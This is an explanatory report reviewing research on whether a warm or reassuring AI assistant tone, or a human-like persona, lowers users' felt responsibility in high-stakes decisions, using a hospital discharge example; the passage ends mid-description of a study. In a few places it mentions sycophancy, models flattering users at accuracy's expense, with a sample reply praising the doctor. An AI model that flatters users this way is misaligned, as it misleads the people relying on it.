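# AI assistants' tone and persona in high-stakes decisions, and the user's sense of responsibility

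## The question, the terms and the argument

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini high-stakes questions, including whether a pain needs a hospital visit, how to word a court filing, where to put retirement savings and how to plan a military operation. The assistants answer in conversational prose that often sounds friendly, upbeat or reassuring. One worry is that this style makes people who act on the advice feel less responsible for their decisions, as a confident colleague might. One proposed remedy is for assistants to speak more gravely when a mistake could do serious harm. Evidence on both the worry and the remedy comes from human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), moral psychology and the study of human-computer interaction. Most of it is indirect, because few experiments vary an assistant's style and also ask users how responsible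 they feel.

### The same advice in two wordings

A 71-year-old hospital patient, four days into treatment for pneumonia, wants to go home. His doctor gives an AI assistant his chart and asks whether she can discharge him today. The assistant might reply, "Discharge today is reasonable. His temperature has been normal for 36 hours and his oxygen saturation is 94% on room air. There is no kidney test since Monday's change of antibiotic." Or it might reply, "Good news, he can go home today! His temperature has been normal for 36 hours and his oxygen saturation is 94% on room air. There's no kidney test since Monday's change of antibiotic. You've looked after him so well!" Both replies recommend discharge, cite the same two findings and mention the missing test, so a doctor who reads either one carefully has the same reasons for and against discharge.

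The replies differ in *tone*, the wording of a message apart from what it recommends. The cheerful reply has more *warmth*, friendliness conveyed by wording such as greetings, praise, empathy and emojis. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives a fairly complete set of instructions for warmth. They tell a model to acknowledge the user's feelings, use contractions and an inclusive "we", and write as if to a trusted friend, while changing only its style. The instructions also include *reassurance*, which is wording that lowers worry about a choice, the person making it or the assistant's reliability. "You've looked after him so well" is reassurance about the doctor. A message can be warm without reassurance, as in "I know you both want him home, and that missing kidney test bothers me."

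Tone and content are also hardest to separate in reassurance. "He'll be fine" is a prediction, and a doctor who relaxes on reading it may be responding to the prediction and not to the friendliness. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) proposes a prompt for AI assistants that separates the two with the sentence "Warmth is a style choice, not a truth modifier." The instruction is clear enough, but models may not follow it, since they are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An experiment on tone therefore has to hold the advice fixed, as the two discharge replies do, because otherwise it measures the effect of telling people different things.

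A *persona* is the stable character an assistant presents, such as a name, a personality and a first-person voice. Because it lasts from one message to the next, a doctor who has chatted with the same breezy assistant for months may hear the breeziness even in a terse reply. Features like the name and the "I" are *anthropomorphic cues*, which can invite people to treat a machine as human-like even without any warmth. *Register* is the level of formality and seriousness a speaker adopts for an occasion. A surgeon who jokes on the ward round but speaks plainly and slowly when explaining the risks of an operation has changed register and is still the same person. Similarly, a model could keep its persona while following the prompt in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*, which calls for a sentence or two of acknowledgement when a user is upset and a professional, careful manner in safety-critical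 cases.

The doctor is the *user*, the person who makes the decision with the assistant's help. She is making a *consequential decision*, one where a mistake could seriously harm someone's health, liberty, finances or life.

### Five meanings of responsibility

Suppose she discharges the patient without the test, and the new antibiotic injures his kidneys. Is she responsible? The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that "responsible" has several senses, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to cases involving AI systems. Five senses matter for this report's question, and each can be present without the others.

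In the thinnest sense, being responsible for an outcome means having caused it. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without it. The doctor's signature and the prescription of the antibiotic pass this test, and so does the assistant's output if she would not have signed without it. Showing that someone caused an outcome does little to settle whether they are to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect, and who may well not be to blame for it.

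For moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues also require that the person could practically have chosen otherwise and was in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. The doctor seems to meet all these conditions, since the missing test was on her screen. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot choose to act other than as they do and so are not moral agents, which would rule out the assistant. If they are right, nobody can hand moral responsibility over to an assistant, and a user who feels that she has done so is mistaken.

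Legal liability has its own rules. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, so the hospital may have to pay even if none of its managers saw the chart. Liability also depends on luck, because negligence requires harm. A doctor who ignores the missing test is not liable if no harm results, however careless she was.

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the person who answers. A hospital's review panel is one such forum. Accountability in this sense doesn't depend on fault, since a blameless doctor may have to appear before the panel, while a careless doctor in a clinic without reviews is accountable to nobody. Bovens distinguishes this narrow meaning from a looser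 one, close to "a sense of responsibility", in which calling someone accountable is mostly a compliment.

The remaining term is *felt responsibility*, a person's own sense that they must answer for a decision and its results. It is independent of fault, as is clearest in a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A sober, attentive lorry driver, travelling at a safe speed, kills a child who runs into the road. According to Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Williams expects the driver to feel a distress something like self-reproach over an event that he caused but is not morally responsible for. Williams calls this agent-regret. Telling the driver that it was not his fault does not remove it, because there remains, in a phrase of Williams's that the legal scholar Voyiakis quotes, "something special about his relation to the happening". For AI assistants, the case that matters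 is the opposite one, in which a doctor is at fault but feels little responsibility because, as she remembers it, the system cleared the patient.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in separating this felt kind from the legal and moral kinds, but its description includes critical thinking and reflection on the consequences of one's acts. That is a reasonable description of a responsible person, but it would spoil any test of the worry about tone, because people who feel less responsible would think less carefully by definition. The narrower meaning leaves out careful thinking, so an experiment can test whether the two are linked. It also differs from the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing an event by one's own action, which researchers sometimes measure in its place. A clerk who stamps forms all day knows that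 he is the one stamping them, but may not feel responsible for what they authorize.

People can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person who takes the blame in this way when a complex automated system fails a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the blame placed on this person protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and did not recover. Two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. American headlines focused on the pilots. Further down in their stories, reporters mentioned that Airbus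 had known of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model, though not yet on that plane.

Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame and left legal liability aside. The two have since diverged in this case. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Arab News reported in *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. Airbus said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026).

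Another of her cases ended differently. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors declined to charge the company, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing ones. So a person in a crumple zone can be partly at fault and still carry more than a fair share of the blame. Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. When software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and not the technicians.

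Writers on AI have applied the idea to advice. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful medicine and a nurse who takes the blame for not catching it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives a purer example, in which a person takes the blame for approving a triage category they had no way to check. The doctor making the discharge decision does have a way to check, since she can order a kidney test.

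The crumple zone concerns the blame that others assign, while the worry about tone concerns how responsible the user feels beforehand, and the two could move in opposite directions. A friendly assistant might leave the doctor feeling that the decision was hardly hers, even though the review panel, the court and the newspapers would later treat it as entirely hers. The proposed remedy, a solemn reminder that "this decision is yours", does some good if the user can check the advice, but otherwise it mostly prepares her to take the blame.

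### The argument and its rival

Set out in full, the case for changing how assistants speak has four premises.

1. A friendly or reassuring style makes users see the assistant as a trustworthy partner.
2. Users who see it as a trustworthy partner feel less responsible for their decisions.
3. Users who feel less responsible check less and decide worse.
4. A change of register would restore felt responsibility at acceptable cost.

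Therefore models should change register when the stakes are high.

Parts of this argument have already been published. The engineer Mary Cummings coined the term "moral buffer" for an interface that distances people from the harm they do through it. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, come close to the first two premises. They write that people increasingly relate to AI systems as partners rather than mere tools, and that those who attribute agency to a system tend to shift responsibility onto it. But they start from perceived agency, the impression that a system acts on its own intentions, and cheerfulness may not produce that impression. A brusque assistant that overrules the doctor might seem much more like an agent than a sweet one that congratulates her. The MIT Sloan Management Review article is about using AI in general, whatever its tone. If a doctor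 feels less responsible with any assistant, however dry, rewording its replies will not help much. To support the second premise as it applies to style, a study has to compare one style with another, rather than AI help with no help.

Feeling more responsible may not lead a doctor to make better decisions. A hospital checklist may make the doctor order the kidney test however responsible she feels. And a doctor who feels the weight of every discharge may keep patients in hospital who ought to go home, which is also an error because it exposes them to infection and takes up beds that others need.

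The fourth premise does not follow from the first three, even if they are true. Removing a cause does not always undo its effect. Trust that grew over months of pleasant exchanges may survive one sober paragraph, and some users may take the sober tone as a sign of expertise and rely on the advice more. The word "acceptable" also makes the premise partly a value judgement, because warmth may matter to a frightened patient, or to a junior doctor who would otherwise be embarrassed to ask.

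A chain like this also weakens as it gets longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cheerful wording raises perceived partnership by 0.3 standard deviations, each standard deviation of partnership lowers felt responsibility by 0.3, and each standard deviation drop in felt responsibility lowers checking by 0.3. If the links are linear and the wording affects checking only through this chain, it lowers checking by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 21,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Even if every link is real, the overall effect could be too small to matter much for any one decision, though it might matter across millions of them.

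A friendly or reassuring tone may instead change *reliance*, which is acting on the assistant's advice, without changing how responsible the user feels. The doctor reads a cheerful, confident reply, skims past the sentence about the kidney test, and signs. The tone has made her easier to persuade, but she still sees the decision as her own and would defend it. The result is the same *overreliance*, which is acting on advice that is wrong.

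The right remedy depends on which route is correct. If people check less because they feel less responsible, it makes sense to word messages so that users feel the decision is theirs. If the rival route is correct, such messages would not address the cause, and it would be more effective to make the missing test hard to overlook. Both routes may operate, in different people or even in the same doctor on different days. To tell them apart, a study has to vary only the wording and measure both felt responsibility and checking. If the original argument is right, both should fall, and the people whose sense of responsibility drops most should be the ones who stop checking. If the rival is right, people should check less while feeling as responsible as ever. Felt responsibility has to be measured carefully, because doctors who are asked whose decision it was may give the answer they think a doctor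 should give.

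## How a machine's help changes felt responsibility

A doctor who discharges a patient with an AI assistant's help might feel less responsible than one who decides alone, however the assistant words its advice. If so, tone can only add to or reduce that effect. Engineers worried about this well before chatbots, and psychologists and economists have since tested it with games, donations and imagined bank loans. Their results conflict even on whether a machine's help lowers or raises felt responsibility, and none of the experiments varied tone.

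### Sharing responsibility and shifting it

When several people could act, each may feel less responsible for acting. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. The standard example is the bystander effect, in which someone who sees an emergency in a crowded street does not call for help because they assume somebody else has. *Displacement of responsibility* means putting it on whoever is in charge. A soldier who pleads that he was following orders is saying that the decision was entirely someone else's. The psychologist Albert Bandura treated both as forms of *moral disengagement*, ways people switch off the self-reproach that would otherwise keep them from doing harm. The doctor might diffuse responsibility by feeling that she and the assistant decided together, or displace it by feeling that the assistant cleared the patient and she only signed.

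Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s are the best-known evidence on how far people will obey an authority. An experimenter told volunteers, who thought they were helping with memory research, to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for his mistakes. The learner was working with the experimenter. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that 35% of the volunteers refused when the learner was in a remote place, and 70% when they could see him. The experimenter gave the orders in both cases, so the difference comes from the volunteers' distance from the learner. These figures don't measure felt responsibility, because someone who obeyed may still have felt fully responsible.

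Cummings's moral buffer combines this kind of distance with authority. Her first case was the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect to a new target in mid-flight with a mouse click. In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, Cummings (2003) argued that a "user-friendly" interface for the missile could weaken operators' sense of responsibility and let them decide faster, without properly considering the consequences. In the later paper, she adds that some missiles can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found many refusals to fight hand to hand but almost none to fire from a distance.

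The authority half of the buffer can also arise outside weapons systems. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital tool that helps staff judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant it for consultation only. But she argues that if it keeps being right, overworked staff may come to follow it by habit and tell themselves that the computer, not they, ended life support. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science undergraduates, who tended to hold computers partly responsible for errors despite knowing computers well. The authority half seems more relevant to a doctor with an AI assistant, since the assistant puts her no farther from her patient.

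Cummings also comes closest of the early writers here to addressing tone. She examined a military planning program whose help feature was a cartoon dog, which she calls "happy, cute, and nonaggressive". She thought such a cheerful picture could help create a moral buffer by making planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She concedes that someone might defend the dog as a way to relieve planners' stress, but replies that making the task more "fun" is the wrong way to do so.

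In the four-premise argument, a friendly assistant lowers felt responsibility by seeming like a trustworthy partner. Cummings's objection is slightly different, because the dog could make planning an attack feel like a video game even to someone who didn't trust it. A cheerful assistant might similarly make the discharge feel like a small matter to a doctor.

Cummings makes this argument without an experiment. She did not compare planners who had the dog with planners who didn't, or ask either group how responsible they felt. The most relevant experiment she cites, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, tested the effect of accountability, meaning having to justify one's decisions. The moral buffer is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about tone, but it has gone untested since 2003.

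### Control, time and a partner called Bobby

Psychologists have run many more experiments on the sense of agency, which they can measure most simply by asking people how much control they felt. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency*, that question can seem bizarre when nobody else could have performed the action. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure, *temporal binding*, which is people's tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. For example, if someone presses a key, a light changes 800 milliseconds later, and they judge the gap to be 700 milliseconds, researchers take the 100-millisecond difference as a sign of agency.

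Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding, in which people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, measures the sense of agency. Some experimenters have found binding when one event caused another and nobody intended anything, and some have found as much binding for involuntary movements as for voluntary ones. Binding may mainly reflect the perception of a causal link. Measuring it also doesn't involve asking people about responsibility.

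*Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) used both measures in an online game. Participants had to stop a circle growing on the screen. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red first.

Participants played some rounds alone and some with "Bobby", a simple program that acted as a partner and could also stop the circle. Bobby stepped in on 30% of rounds, and only when the circle was nearly at full size. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle also changed colour. After each round, participants held down a key for as long as they thought had passed between the tone and the colour change, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

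The two measures of agency moved in opposite directions. In the first experiment, with 123 people, average rated control fell from 69 alone to 63 with Bobby, even though Le and colleagues counted only rounds in which the participant had done the stopping. The intervals participants reproduced also shrank, from 98% of the true length to 91%, which is usually read as a stronger sense of agency. A second experiment with 102 people showed the same pattern, with control falling from 72 to 62 and intervals from 89% to 84%. The evidence is stronger for the drop in rated control, since in the researchers' Bayesian analysis the evidence for the shorter intervals was "anecdotal" in the first experiment and only just reached the conventional threshold when they pooled the two.

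Le and colleagues suggest that people with a partner have to guess whether it will act, which makes the decision harder and leaves them feeling less in control. Pressing the key anyway is then more of a choice than it is for someone playing alone, and earlier experiments had linked choice to stronger binding. They read the ratings as a conscious attribution of responsibility, although the question participants answered was about control. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) likewise reports that people "consciously feel less responsible". The lower ratings may also have been accurate, since a player whose partner might stop the circle does have less control over the game.

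Bobby's avatar was a smiling emoji. In the second experiment, the same face also appeared in rounds where Bobby could only watch. People rated their control at 70 in those rounds, too close to the 72 for people playing alone to count as a difference, so a friendly face without the power to act had little effect on their sense of control. Nobody tested an unsmiling Bobby, so the smile may still have mattered when Bobby could act. An assistant that gives advice falls somewhere between the Bobby who could only watch and the Bobby who could act, because it cannot sign a patient's discharge but may well affect whether the doctor does. An assistant that can enter the order in the hospital's system is much more like the Bobby who could stop the circle.

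The effect may come from having any partner, not specifically an artificial one. In three experiments reported in *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the same university, people rated their control lower with any partner, whether the researchers described it as a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. This looks like ordinary diffusion of responsibility, with a machine having the same effect as another person.

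### Handing a moral decision to a machine

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked about responsibility directly in two experiments with 5,639 participants. By default, $5 went to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, but each participant could instead send $7 to a charity that would give vitamin A to seven children. The researchers actually made the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Anyone who did so would never learn which charity got the money.

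In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and about 7% when it was a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Participants in the second experiment also rated, on a five-point scale, how responsible they wanted to be for the decision, how responsible they felt for its outcome, and how morally obliged they were to make it. The second of these ratings is close to what this report calls felt responsibility. Those who delegated gave ratings about 0.76 points lower on average than those who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI.

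Most of the extra 0.24-point gap comes from people who kept the decision, who felt 0.16 points more responsible when the alternative was an AI rather than a human. People who delegated to an AI felt only about 0.08 points less responsible than people who delegated to a human. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that cause and effect are unclear because participants chose whether to delegate. Delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who already felt little responsibility may have been the ones who delegated.

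In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to a human wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to an AI. These were 12 and 13 people respectively, because many more participants chose the AI. The most common reason for choosing the AI was that it would decide better, although the researchers had not told participants how it worked. It was a neural network trained on other participants' choices. The AI's extra appeal therefore seems to have come from its supposed competence rather than a wish to escape responsibility.

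Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in AI's competence was partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a human rated it at 2.47 in both cases. If people were only reporting what they thought of AI, real money should have made no difference. The effect is small, but random assignment makes it better evidence than the comparison between people who delegated and people who didn't.

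In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided a sum of money between themselves and a recipient, and those who involved an AI gave significantly less. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to involve the AI, part of the difference in giving may exist because stingier people chose to involve it.

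The evidence is thinner for assistants that advise and leave the decision with the user. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine buying a phone on someone else's suggestion and regretting it. Self-blame averaged 8.4 out of 10 when the suggestion came from a shop clerk and 6.6 when it came from an algorithm on a website. In a second scenario, set a year later, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4. This is the result that best fits the worry that a machine's help makes people feel less responsible, but it is weak. The researchers kept only 38 of their 85 participants, and the first difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09) while the second only just met it (p = 0.04). They found no difference in regret or guilt, which one would expect to fall along with self-blame, and none in disappointment, which they had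 expected to be greater after the algorithm's suggestion.

### Taking more of the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that suggest the opposite. The 1,801 participants were asked to imagine a two-member team that processes bank loans. An audit finds the team at fault, for instance for discriminating against applicants, but does not identify which member caused the problem. The human's teammate is another employee in some versions and an AI system in others. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100.

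People assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI rather than a person, by between 7 and 14 points and typically about 10. This held when they imagined themselves in the team. In the fourth experiment, they assigned themselves 56 points alongside an AI and 45 alongside a colleague. They assigned more to a stranger called Jo, 64 and 55 points respectively, but working with an AI raised the score by about the same amount for both. The effect was much the same for a trivial filing error as for falsified financial records. Results differed slightly in *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, a study of managers by the Poznań University of Economics and Business. The managers distinguished between working with an AI and working with a person only when the scenario involved a breach of ethical norms.

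Nyilasy and colleagues think people working with an AI take more blame, even for a mistake they may not have made, because they see the AI as a constrained implementer and the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. A constrained implementer works within limits that others have set, so it has little freedom to choose. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as much more autonomous relative to an AI than relative to a colleague, and that difference statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect on responsibility. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, so its link to responsibility is a correlation. People who had already decided to blame the human may have rated him as more autonomous to match.

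These experiments have other limits. Nobody lent any money, the researchers did not preregister their predictions, and the AI was described only as "an AI system", with no voice, name or manner. The most important limit is that the slider divides a fixed total between the human and the AI, so it cannot show whether someone feels very responsible or hardly responsible at all.

### Choosing an adviser who can share the blame

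If a machine cannot carry much blame, people who want to share responsibility are likely to prefer a human adviser. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 participants considered a medical or a financial decision, rated how responsible each kind of adviser would be, and chose one. They rated human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, and those ratings affected how likely they were to choose the human. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that made it harder to shift responsibility to the adviser. The disclaimer changed how responsible the human adviser seemed but not how responsible the algorithm seemed, perhaps because people had never expected an algorithm to take responsibility. Users may therefore already believe that an AI assistant cannot take responsibility, even without a reminder.

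*When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know*, an American Marketing Association summary of a meta-analysis, reports that people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it but rated AI advice as equally good when they were only observing. Felt responsibility may help explain this difference, but it is not the only explanation, since the summary attributes the preference for human-recommended health plans to perceived empathy and trust.

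Hüholt and Szech's participants preferred delegating to the AI over delegating to a human, but the human was a randomly chosen stranger whose existing choice the researchers would copy. Such a person has no expertise and will never answer to anyone for the result. A senior colleague who advises a doctor may have to face a review panel with her, and an AI assistant can't share accountability in that way.

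### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

| Experiments | Comparison | When people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | With Bobby or alone | After each round of a game | Rated control 5 to 10 points lower out of 100 with Bobby |
| Hüholt and Szech | Delegating or deciding | Right after the choice, before any outcome | Responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a 5-point scale after delegating |
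| Beretta and colleagues | A computer's suggestion or a clerk's | After an imagined bad purchase | Self-blame nearly 2 points lower on a 10-point scale with the computer |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An AI teammate or a human one | After an imagined audit | Human's share 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 with the AI |

Only the first two rows compare having help with having none or turning it down. Nyilasy and colleagues compared help from an AI with help from a colleague. Their participants took about half of the responsibility when they imagined working with an AI, and somewhat less than half with a colleague. Someone deciding alone would have had no one to share responsibility with on the study's slider. It is therefore consistent to say that people feel less responsible with an AI's help than when deciding alone, and less responsible still with a human's help. Only Beretta and colleagues'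 small study clearly conflicts with this. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel, which Hüholt and Szech review, found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams that included a machine.

Felt responsibility also depends on how the person uses the machine. Delegating lets people avoid a decision, and those who delegate may want to feel less responsible. Nyilasy's imagined employees had no such choice, because the bank had put them in the team and the audit had already found the team at fault. The doctor who reads an assistant's advice and makes up her own mind has not delegated the decision. If she gets used to signing whatever it recommends, she has effectively delegated, and the donation experiments become the better guide to how she will feel.

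Timing matters just as much for the worry about tone, because felt responsibility can make a doctor check the kidney test only if she feels it before she signs. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about blame for a failure that had already come to light, when the human is the obvious person to ask for an explanation. Someone could feel little responsibility while approving a loan and a great deal once the auditors arrive, and the experiments would measure only the later feeling.

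Imagined stakes are another possible explanation, though probably a smaller one. People who imagine a scandal at a bank can take the blame without facing any consequences. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30% and lowered delegation to a human from 21% to 16%. People were thus slightly more willing to leave a hard decision to the AI when the consequences were real, which is consistent with the worry.

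The greatest disagreement about responsibility may be among the participants themselves. In Nyilasy and colleagues' first experiment, answers about an AI teammate had a standard deviation of 33 points, compared with 24 for a human teammate. Answers spread evenly along the whole slider would have given 29, so many people must have assigned nearly all the responsibility to themselves or nearly all of it to the AI. Beretta and colleagues also found that self-blame varied much more after a computer's suggestion than after a clerk's. Some people apparently see a tool that leaves them fully responsible, while others see an agent that shares or takes over the decision. These views can also mix, as in research described in *Who's to Blame?* (Neuroscience News), where people who regarded a driver's AI assistant as a mere tool still assigned it part of the responsibility.

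If that is the deciding factor, a friendly tone would lower felt responsibility only if it moved people from the first view towards the second. The most likely effect of warm wording is to make an assistant seem to understand how the user feels. Nyilasy and colleagues included understanding feelings in their measure of how much of a mind people saw in the teammate, along with telling right from wrong, remembering and planning. That measure did not significantly predict how people divided responsibility, but the teammate's perceived freedom to choose did. An assistant that cheerfully defers to the doctor on every point may seem to have very little freedom, and might leave her feeling more responsible than a curt one that tells her what to do.

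## Whether a human-like persona changes felt responsibility

If the argument about tone is right, people should feel less responsible when they work with a machine that seems like a partner than with one that seems like a tool. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested versions of this idea using computers with personalities, robots with faces and software with a first name. Most researchers varied how human-like the machine seemed rather than how warmly it spoke, and several asked about the machine's responsibility but not the user's.

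### Computers that resemble their users

People tend to take credit for their successes and blame something else for their failures, which psychologists call *self-serving bias*. Computers are easy to blame, and Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, tested whether people would blame a computer less if its personality was like their own. They assigned 80 people to eight equal groups, which differed in whether the computer's personality resembled the user's, whether the outcome was good or bad, and how much control the user had.

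After a bad outcome, people whose computer was similar to them were less likely to blame the computer and more likely to blame themselves than people whose computer was dissimilar. After a good outcome, they were more likely to credit the computer and less likely to take the credit.

This finding fits poorly with the argument about tone. If that argument were right, a doctor who is comfortable with her assistant would feel less responsible when a discharge goes wrong, but these users took more of the blame. They gave away some of the responsibility only after a success, and sharing credit for a good discharge does not harm the patient. They also made these judgements after the outcome, not while they were deciding.

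Moon later found a similar result for self-disclosure in *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003). People who had told a computer personal things about themselves showed less self-serving bias towards it. Anyone who consults an AI assistant about an illness or a debt has to disclose some personal information, whatever the assistant's tone.

A persona can resemble the user without being friendly. A brusque surgeon may have more in common with a brusque assistant than with a cheerful one, and a cheerful persona would resemble only cheerful users. Control had a simpler effect. People to whom Moon and Nass gave more control attributed the outcome more to themselves, whether it was good or bad. A doctor who can order another test or refuse to sign has a good deal of control with any assistant.

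Later studies of this bias have been largely inconclusive. *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) reports more self-serving bias among users of more autonomous software. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. They then told each student, regardless of performance, that they had placed 1st or 68th out of 74. Students who thought they had won claimed more control over the game, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06). The difference was clearest among the less sociable students. Among the sociable ones, who also saw more intention in the app, winning or losing made less difference or even had the reverse effect. That fits Moon and Nass's finding if sociable people are more inclined to treat an app as a teammate, but the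 sample was very small, and the question about control measured something closer to the sense of agency than to felt responsibility.

### A robot with a face

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) provides the best evidence that a human-like partner lowers felt responsibility. In the study, 292 students collected parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip. The student read out each item on a list, Chip said which drawer held it, and the student put it in a bin on Chip's tray. Chip was either a man, a robot with a human-like covering, or the same robot in a silver box. The human-like robot had a face, hair, a denim shirt, khaki trousers and a baseball cap. A hidden operator, the same man who played the human Chip, drove both robots and spoke for them from one script, so the students heard the same voice and much the same words, and the two robots differed only in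 looks.

After the students finished the task, the researchers showed each of them a score sheet with invented scores between 72% and 100% for the four bins. The students then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they felt that the task was theirs, that it was their job to perform well, that they were obliged to perform well, that success depended on them, and that their performance was beyond their control. These questions come close to measuring felt responsibility, although the last two also measure control.

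Felt responsibility averaged 4.64 with the human-like robot and 5.02 with the machine-like one (p = 0.01), a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Students also gave the human-like robot more of the credit, 4.50 against 4.13, but not significantly more of the blame. Hinds and colleagues told some students that Chip was their subordinate, others that he was their peer, and others that he was their supervisor. The difference in felt responsibility was larger in some of these groups than in others.

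| Partner | Subordinate | Peer | Supervisor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.81 |
| Human-like robot | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.64 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.24 | 4.92 | 4.88 | 5.02 |

The two robots differed by 0.62 points when they were subordinates and by less than 0.3 points otherwise. Since companies usually present AI assistants as helpers, the figures for subordinates are the most relevant to the doctor. Hinds and colleagues had predicted that people would feel most responsible when working with the machine-like subordinate, because they would treat it like a hammer or a shovel, which cannot take responsibility.

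If human-likeness lowers felt responsibility, the human partner should have lowered it most, but the average with him was between those for the two robots. The researchers also counted how often students said "we", "us" and "our", as a sign that they saw the robot as a partner. Students used these words slightly less with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one, 2.9 against 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the human-like robot lowered felt responsibility, but the study did not demonstrate that this was because it seemed like a partner.

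Students did not rely much more on the human-like robot, either. The researchers had built five problems into the task, such as a drawer with too few parts, and used videotapes to check whether students consulted the robot, Chip, about them. Reliance averaged 4.60 out of 5 with the human-like robot and 4.42 with the machine-like one (p = 0.18), though scores this high left little room for a difference. Across the whole experiment, how responsible students felt had almost no relation to how much they relied on Chip (r = −0.06). Chip had better information about these problems, so consulting it was sensible, and the experiment can't show whether students would have followed bad advice.

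Hinds and colleagues recommend machine-like robots for work where people should feel personally responsible or where the robot may be unreliable. They suggest human-like robots where the burden of responsibility would be too heavy for a person. Their argument for human-like robots resembles the defence of the cartoon dog that Cummings rejected.

### Software called Tom

Chip's coverings changed his looks but not his words. Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach, in *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?*, came closer to varying the words. They had 266 people design a birthday card online. For some, a cartoon guide gave the instructions in the first person, starting with "Hi, I'm Tom!" The others read the same instructions as plain text, with "Tip" in place of "My tip".

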